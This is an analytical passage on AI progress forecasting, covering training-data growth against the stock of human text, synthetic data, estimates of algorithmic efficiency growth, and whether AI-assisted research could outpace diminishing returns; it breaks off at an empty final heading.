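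### How fast training sets have grown

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, fitted an exponential to the training set sizes of about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found growth of 2.4-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.0). Epoch AI elsewhere gives 3.7-fold. The rate depends heavily on which models the fit includes. Many early entries in Epoch AI's table are academic models trained on only a million or so words, which makes later growth look steep. But Google's 2016 translation system used 390 billion data points, slightly more than GPT-3 did four years later.

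General-purpose models since GPT-3 give a more consistent series. The table lists those whose training sets were among the largest of their time. The data are from Epoch AI, except the figures for Llama 4 Scout, which is from Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, and MiMo-V2.5, which is Xiaomi's own.

| Model | Date | Training set (trillions of tokens) | Growth per year since the previous row |
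|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.37 | |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 | 2.1× |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | March 2023 | 4.9 | 3.7× |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 2.8× |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 2.8× |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 48 | about 1.2× |

From GPT-3 to Llama 4 Scout, training data grew roughly exponentially, at 2.6-fold a year, a little faster than the square-root rule requires. Growth then seems to have slowed, which fits the token counts of other recent models. DeepSeek went from 15 trillion tokens for V3 in December 2024 to 33 trillion in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about 1.7-fold a year. Z.ai used 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

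These figures are weak evidence of a slowdown. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the size of their training sets, and the Llama 4 and MiMo figures include images as well as text. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers used for comparison.

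Slower growth in training sets also needn't mean that text is scarce. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the square-root rule, that much compute calls for only 4 trillion tokens. By returning to 20 tokens per parameter, Alibaba could use 80 times as much compute on a larger model before it needed more data. Xiaomi made a similar change within one model family, training the larger MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, far fewer than it used for the smaller model.

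### The stock of human text

To estimate how much text exists, Villalobos and colleagues start with Google's index, which they put at 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Adding up their estimates of the text people upload each year gives 3,100 trillion tokens, which they treat as an upper bound because it includes private messages and closed platforms.

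Much of the text on the web is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues conclude that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss in performance. In one experiment they cite, researchers filtered a web crawl to a fifth of its size, discarded half of that, and got their best model from the remaining tenth.

However, a model can learn from the same text more than once, though it learns less from each pass. Earlier research estimated that repetition could at most be worth having 3 to 15 times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at five times, because developers typically make only one to four passes. As a rough check, taking a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling it for repetition gives about 300 trillion, which matches their estimate of the *effective stock* (90 per cent interval: 100 to 1,000 trillion). They expect the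 raw stock to grow by at most 10 per cent a year, so it can't keep up with demand that more than doubles each year.

Their median estimate is that a training run will use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025, it will reach that amount in mid-2028.

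A similar calculation can start from the 48 trillion tokens used to train MiMo-V2.5. The table shows how many years from 2026 it would take a training set of that size to grow to match the effective stock.

| Growth of training sets per year | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× (latest step among disclosed sets) | 4 | 10 | 17 |
| 1.7× (DeepSeek-V3 to V4) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
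| 2.2× (square-root rule) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 3.7× (Epoch AI's average) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

If training datasets grow 2.2-fold a year, as the square-root rule requires, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of data changes the date it runs out by less than three years. The growth rate matters more. If it slowed to 1.2-fold a year, the stock would last almost eight years longer under the middle estimate of its size.

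The forecast has already been pushed back once. In 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. They estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, which Meta exceeded with Llama 3 in April 2024. But they had underestimated the supply of usable text by assuming that half of any good training set had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better, which raised the estimated stock fivefold. Accounting for repeated training on the same text raised it another two to five times. This makes it reasonable to doubt the 2028 date as well, though another revision of the same size would delay it by only about three or four years.

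### Using more or less data than the rule recommends

Developers often choose a smaller model and more data because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they use k times the recommended number of tokens per parameter with the same compute, they need √k times as much data. With k at 5, that is one extra year's growth, so Villalobos and colleagues bring the exhaustion date forward to 2027. With k at 100, developers need ten times the data and the date becomes 2025. No developer had reported a training set near 300 trillion tokens by the end of that year, so few can have used a k of 100 for their largest models.

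When text runs out, developers can do the reverse and put all further compute into larger models. The scaling law shows how much this would help. Take a model trained on 300 trillion tokens, with one parameter for every 20. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula, its loss is 0.023 above the floor, of which 0.0125 comes from limited size and 0.0105 from limited data. A larger model can reduce only the part that comes from size:

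| Progress equivalent to this much more compute | Compute needed if data can also grow | Compute needed if data is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10× | 16× |
| 32× | 32× | 210× |
| 100× | 100× | impossible |

Villalobos and colleagues likewise find that the gains level off at about two further orders of magnitude. With compute growing fivefold a year, the first tenfold step would take 21 months instead of 17, and the next step, to 32-fold, would take another 19 months instead of nine. A forecaster tracking only compute would miss this slowdown, because compute would still follow a straight line on a logarithmic plot while progress from pre-training flattened out.

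Other sources of human data would postpone exhaustion only slightly. Private messages and closed platforms might delay it by a year and a half, if developers could solve the privacy problems and persuade rival companies to pool their users' data. Paying ten million people to type all day, every day, would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Data as a product of compute

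An AI system can write much faster than that. In 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Most of this text would make poor training data, because a model learns little from its own unfiltered output. But if a program can check the output, as it can in much of mathematics, a developer can keep only what is correct and train the next model on it.

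A rough calculation shows what this does to the limit on data. Training a model on one token takes about 6N operations, and generating one with a model of the same size takes about 2N. If a developer has to generate m tokens for every one it keeps, each training token costs

6N + 2N × m = (6 + 2m) × N

If the developer keeps half of what it generates, m is 2 and each training token takes 10N operations instead of 6N. If it keeps one token in twenty, each takes 46N, nearly eight times as many as training on existing text. This is a one-off increase, which compute growing fivefold a year would offset in about 15 months. As long as m stays constant, the developer can then increase both model size and the amount of data 2.2-fold a year without depending on a limited stock of outside text. The calculation leaves out the compute needed for checking and assumes that a generated token is as useful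 for training as a human-written one.

Better models produce more correct answers, so m falls and the same compute yields more data for the next model. This positive feedback is limited because m can't fall below 1, so the compute required can't fall below 8N. A model that always succeeds at a set of tasks also has little left to learn from them, so the developer needs harder tasks, which raise m again. If tasks get harder as fast as models improve, generated data only keeps exponential growth going. It makes growth faster than exponential only if AI systems also get better at inventing useful tasks or at learning from each one.

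The best-known way of producing such tasks is a *reinforcement-learning environment*, a program that gives a model a task, lets it act and scores the result. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares these environments to video games that a model can play very fast. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Environments for AI agents include tasks such as fixing software, where a test shows whether the repair works. A model can make many attempts in one environment, whereas it soon stops benefiting from rereading a document.

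Developers now rely on this kind of data. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large-scale pipeline that generates examples of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek added agentic data partway through training to improve the model's coding. It also used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. According to Transformer, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, and some people guess that the companies use around 20 per cent of their compute to generate data.

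It is much harder to tell how far generated text has replaced human text in pre-training. Tramel keeps a public tracker of synthetic data in pre-training, but for models such as Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 it lists only total tokens, with the synthetic share still to be determined. If much of the latest training sets is synthetic, developers have used less of the stock of human text than their totals suggest, and the years-left table is too pessimistic.

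### Where answers are hard to check

Training models on AI output that nobody can easily check may make them worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic data, a problem known as *model collapse*. This also threatens the stock of human-written text, because AI-generated pages are now mixed in with it on the web. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced and templated pages for this reason. AI progress therefore also has a small negative feedback on the supply of data.

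Mixing generated text with human text reduces the problem, but the supply of human text may then become the limit again. If human text has to make up at least a third of a training set, generated text can at most triple the usable stock. With training sets growing 2.2-fold a year, that delays the limit by 16 months. Generated data removes the limit only in fields where the human share can keep shrinking, as it can in chess and probably in much of mathematics and programming.

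Environments also take people to build. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI companies, told Transformer that the main bottleneck is human expertise. For example, building environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them to hire. He warns that building too quickly will "just produce slop". He has a commercial interest in describing environments as hard to make, but he has also seen the problem first-hand. AI systems may eventually take over the work, though they would first have to learn what the experts know.

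Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this will slow an intelligence explosion by several years. Much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know exists only in their heads. Even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and talked through the job, he expects that collecting enough recordings would take months and that the first attempt to learn from them would fail.

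Tom Davidson, co-author of Forethought's analysis of the software loop, replies that an AI system could discover a better way of learning and then need far less data in every field. He argues that people show this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. The comparison leaves out the roughly 16 years the teenager has already spent learning how objects and people move, but even that experience is small compared with a modern training set. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 600 million words in 16 years, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Davidson is probably right that models can learn much more from each example, but the human case is not evidence of how soon developers will find out how.

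A more efficient learner would still have to wait for results. A software test can finish in seconds, so a model can try something, learn from the result and try again thousands of times a day. If each result takes three months, as it might for a business decision or a drug trial, the model gets only four rounds a year. More chips allow more attempts at once but don't shorten the wait between rounds.

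## How fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and whether it depends on compute

Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from a factor of about 1.6 to 60 a year. Recent experiments suggest that much of the past improvement depended on compute growing at the same time. Many forecasters nonetheless multiply an estimate of efficiency growth by the growth of compute, as if efficiency would keep improving at the same rate even if developers stopped building data centres.

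### From test scores to a rate of progress

Researchers start with models whose training compute, release date and performance they know. They fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and date, then hold performance fixed and calculate how much less compute a later model needs. In a simple version, a model's score S depends on its training compute C and on the quality of the methods available at the time, b:

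S = k × ln C + b

The coefficient k measures how much extra compute helps. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of

exp(Δb / k)

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated growth of efficiency. If b rises by 0.3 a year, efficiency grows 4.5-fold a year when k is 0.20 and 12-fold when k is 0.12.

A cruder method doesn't require estimating k. The researcher picks a level of performance, lists each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. With few models, the line can be implausibly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

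The measured gain also depends on the performance level chosen as the target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out about the study that found a 44-fold gain since AlexNet. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to add little. For a hard target, old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so better algorithms appear to account for nearly all the progress.

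### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The standard figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. It extends Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law by multiplying each model's parameters and training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so a newer model is treated as larger and trained on more text. Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, and 22,000-fold over the period.

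With updated data, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

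Other figures are close to the threefold rate but support it only weakly, because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists a guess by Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year and an estimate of 3 times based on the falling prices of open models, whereas the threefold rate comes from a fitted loss curve.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates k, the rise in score per unit of log compute, by comparing models within three LLaMA families. Models in each family share a training recipe but differ in compute, so differences in their scores should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b, the part of the score not explained by compute, rose by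 0.297 a year. Together, these figures imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about 6-fold a year, since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6. However, using k from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4-fold growth a year, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20-fold.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It draws lines through the most compute-efficient models at a dozen levels of a benchmark index. The median line implies a 16-fold efficiency gain each year, and a weighted average implies about 60-fold.

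| Estimate | Models released | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Loss after pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, k from model families | up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, k from all models | up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 2.7–3.5× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, models of similar capability | up to 2025 | Compute needed for a fixed score | about 10× | 2–400× |
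| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Compute needed for a fixed score | 16× | 2–30,000× |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Compute needed for a fixed score | 60× | 2–30,000× |

Much of the disagreement comes from how growth is estimated. From the same benchmark results, Ho and colleagues get estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth ranging from 2.7 to 10 times a year. The lowest figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. A fit to all models at once attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, which makes k, the estimated effect of compute, too large.

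### Matching an old model and building a better one

MIRI's figures are also higher because they measure *catch-up progress*, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. Forecasts of new capabilities depend on progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to copy.

Catching up is easier partly because of *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, even though DistilBERT couldn't have learned with so little compute without it. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main estimate for this reason.

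In one striking case in MIRI's data, EXAONE 4.0, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached the same level of the index as Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters released a year earlier. Some of this improvement may come from tuning newer models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which moves part of the compute from training to inference.

One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Removing both models lowered the average from 57× to 44× per year but left the median at 16×, so the commenter withdrew that claim. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, though he forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

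Catch-up progress probably multiplies algorithmic efficiency by ten or more each year. Progress at the frontier seems slower, perhaps 3 to 10 times a year, but the evidence is poor. Epoch AI guesses 10 times a year once improvements in reinforcement learning and other post-training are included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

### Innovations that save more at larger scale

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as those behind GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such large gains by removing individual improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

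They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most of these changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, though multiplying the individual savings would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the model for each token, brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

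Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. For both designs, the loss above its floor falls as a power of compute, but the transformer's falls faster. If the transformer's loss is proportional to C^(−p) and the LSTM's to C^(−q), the LSTM needs more compute to match it by a factor proportional to

C^(p/q − 1)

The measured exponents were p = 0.093 and q = 0.067, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. At one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss, which took the transformer roughly 27 times as much compute as the first level, the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the transformer. Reversing four later improvements to the transformer hardly changed how fast its loss fell with scale.

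Another gain that grows with scale came when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected an influential scaling law that allocated most additional compute to larger models and too little to data. The error wasted a larger share of compute as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that fixing it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023 training runs. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, but the same calculation with the corrected coefficients gives about 2.4.

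Extrapolating to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gives a combined efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Moving to the transformer accounts for 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, and balancing model size and data better accounts for 1.9. These two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would have been only about 20-fold.

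The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure is an extrapolation about five orders of magnitude beyond the tested range. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 instead of 3,360. The finding that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs is much more secure than the size of the total.

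The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues count it as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which it grows. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

### What a compute slowdown would do to efficiency

Even if every developer kept using the same transformer design and nobody invented anything new, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM would rise by about 63 per cent a year as training compute grew fourfold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. Measured against today's transformer, efficiency would stay the same. A forecaster using the LSTM as the baseline could therefore report exponential progress in algorithms when only the size of the training runs had changed.

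This can also lead to counting the same gain twice. If a forecaster measures efficiency against an LSTM, the resulting effective compute belongs in the LSTM's scaling law. Loss already falls faster with compute in the transformer's law, so using that law instead would count the transformer's better scaling twice.

The 88 per cent share overstates how much progress would have stopped without more compute, because even small models benefit from using transformers. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did, and would have doubled about every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Roughly half of the growth therefore depended on larger training runs.

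The table shows what this would mean if efficiency now triples each year and compute quadruples. The right-hand columns assume that half of efficiency growth, measured in doublings per year, rises and falls with compute growth.

| Growth of compute per year | Effective compute if efficiency is independent | Efficiency if half depends on compute | Effective compute if half depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
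| 4× | 12× | 3× | 12× |
| 2× | 6× | 2.3× | 4.6× |
| none | 3× | 1.7× | 1.7× |

Slower efficiency growth would thus add to a compute slowdown instead of making up for it. Existing discoveries save less in smaller models, and this effect adds to the slower pace of discovery in the research equation. The remaining 1.7-fold growth isn't guaranteed either, since most of the progress Forethought finds at a fixed 10^18 FLOP came from one invention, the transformer.

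Limited compute could also make the best ideas hard to recognise. An innovation that saves little compute in a small test, or even does harm, might save a great deal in a large training run. But Forethought notes that each new scale might reveal many useful methods that researchers couldn't have noticed before. In that case, progress after a large build-up of compute could be faster than the historical record suggests, even if compute then stopped growing.

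### How much of the gain comes from better data

Epoch AI suggests, based on Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data explains most of the gain. Developers used to train on largely uncurated web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, choose the mix of sources carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars by August 2025. Millidge sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to matter more, including new optimisers and progress in reinforcement learning, though he attributes part of the latter to better data.

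Gundlach and colleagues couldn't settle this, because they trained and tested every model on the same collection of web text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the gains from better data and better models. They took one public training recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the six years, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

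Moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 times a year. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, but they overlapped, as in Gundlach and colleagues' tests. The models were small, and the tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han add that better model designs may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 10^19 FLOP can't show.

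Gains from better data could shrink with scale, because a small model can learn only some of what is in its training data, while a large one can benefit even from poor text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this on a 670-million-token sample of the web and five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and models of at least 330 million parameters. Some models even improved when documents with their words in random order were added.

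This is partly because filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found the same reversal in models trained on images and captions. Keeping only the top 10 to 20 per cent of the data worked best in short runs, but looser filtering worked better once training was 20 times as long.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that a web collection of 240 trillion tokens could work better without filtering once training compute reaches about 10^30 FLOP, 2,000 times what Grok 4 used. Filtering should therefore remain useful for years, but the compute it saves at 10^19 FLOP may overstate what it saves for a frontier model. None of these experiments tested synthetic data or reinforcement-learning environments, where developers now spend much of their effort. If those are the main source of recent gains, efficiency may depend less on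 larger training runs than Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest. Epoch AI finds this plausible because models improved during 2025 without much apparent growth in training compute.

### Whether the growth is exponential

None of these series is long and clean enough to distinguish exponential growth from slower or faster growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers the longest period, but its formula assumes a constant yearly rate, so it would give an average rate even if progress had been speeding up or slowing down. Its interval is also wide, at 1.5 to 64 times a year. That is 0.6 to 6 doublings a year, so the pace could have tripled and stayed within the interval. MIRI's lines each go through two to eight models and cover at most two and a half years.

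The main estimates measure different things, so their rise in order of publication, from 3 times a year to 6 and then to 16 or 60, may not reflect acceleration. A speed-up after 2023 is still possible, because *Algorithmic progress in language models* leaves out the training that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that this training improved early reasoning models on some benchmarks as much as ten times the pre-training compute would have. But that gain could be a single jump, and a jump near the end of a short series looks the same as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

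Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic progress has been more irregular, with many small improvements and an occasional large one. Smooth growth in compute can hide this, because an invention like the transformer saves more compute each year as training runs get larger.

### How low the compute requirement can go

Efficiency can't improve forever on a fixed task, because training always takes some compute. If the requirement starts at C₀ and falls at a rate g towards a floor F, it is

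F + (C₀ − F) × e^(−gt)

Suppose the floor is a thousandth of the starting level and efficiency at first triples every year. After four years, efficiency has grown 75-fold, compared with 81-fold without a floor. After eight years, it has grown about 870-fold instead of 6,600-fold. The floor is barely noticeable in the first four years, even though it cuts the eight-year gain by nearly nine tenths.

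Something similar may have happened with older kinds of algorithms, such as those for sorting lists. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers improved 34 per cent of the known algorithm families during the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Some algorithms may already have been as fast as mathematically possible, or researchers may have found the easy improvements first.

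The floor for a language model is much harder to locate. If EXAONE's score reflects real ability, a model can match last year's large models with less than a hundredth of their parameters, so the floor for that level of ability must be low. But when a small model learns from a larger one, the total compute behind its ability includes the compute used to train the larger model. So the floor may be far higher for the first developer to reach a capability than for those that follow.

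Harder capabilities presumably require more compute at minimum, and today's methods may also be much further above that minimum. If Forethought is right that software could improve a trillionfold in total, reaching the limit would take 12 years if it improved tenfold a year and 25 years if it improved threefold. A limit that distant would hardly affect a forecast for 2030. The compute needed for simple skills could stop falling much sooner, so if the catch-up curve for an old benchmark flattened, that wouldn't mean progress at the frontier was about to slow.

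## Whether AI's help to research outweighs diminishing returns

If software can still improve a trillionfold, its ultimate limits won't stop AI-driven research from accelerating any time soon, but diminishing returns might. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when the returns to research, r, are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1. Researchers have estimated r from the history of technology. In 2026 several of them also tried to calculate how strong the feedback already is, while people still do much of the work.

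### Estimates of r from past research

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). They found that research effort had risen in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, while each researcher achieved less. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

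Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period while research effort doubled just over four times, so r is about 5, still well above 1. Progress would have slowed with a constant number of researchers, and would have sped up enormously if each doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers.

Software has a shorter record. *Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared methods for estimating such returns and applied them to cases including software. Its estimates for software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

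For AI, Forethought compared how fast software became more efficient with how fast the number of researchers grew. Efficiency doubled every 25 days in the video game Dota, every four to six months in translation, and every 15 or 16 months in image recognition. For language models, Forethought used a doubling time of six months, a compromise between the eight-month estimate for training and an estimate of about four months for running models. The four-month estimate also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, so Forethought concluded that r was probably above 1, although its range of 0.5 to 2 includes values below 1.

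The estimate of r depends heavily on which growth rates are used, because r is the number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times for everything that goes into a frontier model. It reports that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The table shows the value of r for different combinations of these rates.

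| Growth of efficiency per year | Research effort doubles yearly | Research effort triples yearly | Research effort quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3× | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10× | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Better data would narrow this range, but the laboratories publish little. Outsiders know roughly how many people a laboratory employs, but not how many do research. They know almost nothing about how much compute AI systems use when helping with that research. Estimates of training compute have also become less certain since 2024, which makes estimates of efficiency less certain too.

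### Researchers and their compute grew together

Even perfect data on growth rates might not show how much AI progress came from more researchers and how much from more compute, because the compute available to researchers has also grown rapidly every year. Suppose the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and the efficiency of software all triple each year. Because both inputs grew at the same rate, the data would fit equally well whether the extra researchers explain all of the progress, the extra compute does, or each explains part of it. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that applying the standard economic model of r to AI raises such difficulties.

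The explanation matters a great deal if AI multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. Suppose effort depends on labour L and experimental compute X as

E = L^s × X^(1−s)

If a company spends its money well, s should equal labour's share of research costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With s at one third, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Progress on fixed compute accelerates only if s × r is above 1, so r would have to exceed 3.

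Forethought replies that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run twice as many experiments whenever efficiency doubles. Labour and the number of experiments then grow together, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. But this works only if experiments can stay the same size. If researchers learn little from small models and need ever larger experiments, the gain in efficiency may not increase the number of useful experiments they can run.

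### How well researchers can replace experiments

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (no longer the logistic function). A common formula for research effort is

E = (a × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × X^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where a sets the relative importance of labour. When σ is 1, this reduces to the simpler formula above, with s equal to a. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are *complements*, and a shortage of one eventually limits the whole. If σ is above 1, they are *substitutes*, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

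The table shows how much effort increases when the number of researchers grows but compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and a is one half.

| σ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 2.9× | 17× | 512× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× | no limit |

With σ at 0.5, a million AI researchers could at most double the pace of research. With σ at 0.9, the pace still has a ceiling, but one high enough to allow a very large acceleration. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far σ is from 1, as well as whether it is above or below 1.

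Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI laboratories responded to changing prices. As compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a laboratory should use more compute per researcher, by an amount that depends on σ. Their two estimates disagreed. Labour and compute came out as substitutes when they counted all compute alike, but as complements when they counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at the scale of the largest current models.

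For example, suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much per researcher. Compute per researcher has grown by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest models also take 100 times as much compute to train. Each frontier-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, because it needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The number of these experiments per researcher didn't change when their price rose, so σ is 0. The same purchases thus suggest either that AI researchers could easily make up for scarce compute or that they couldn't at all.

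The truth is probably between the two, because researchers learn something from small experiments but can't test everything that way. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer saves more compute in larger training runs supports the frontier-scale version. OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, but it hasn't published how large its other runs were. Any estimate of σ also comes from years when laboratories had hundreds or thousands of researchers, and may not hold for millions of automated ones.

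Laboratories could also adapt to a compute shortage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, but would have more reason if their compute stopped growing. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed set of chips would have the same incentive. This makes a complete stop in progress less likely, but nobody has measured how much such a search would find.

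### Calculating the strength of the loop

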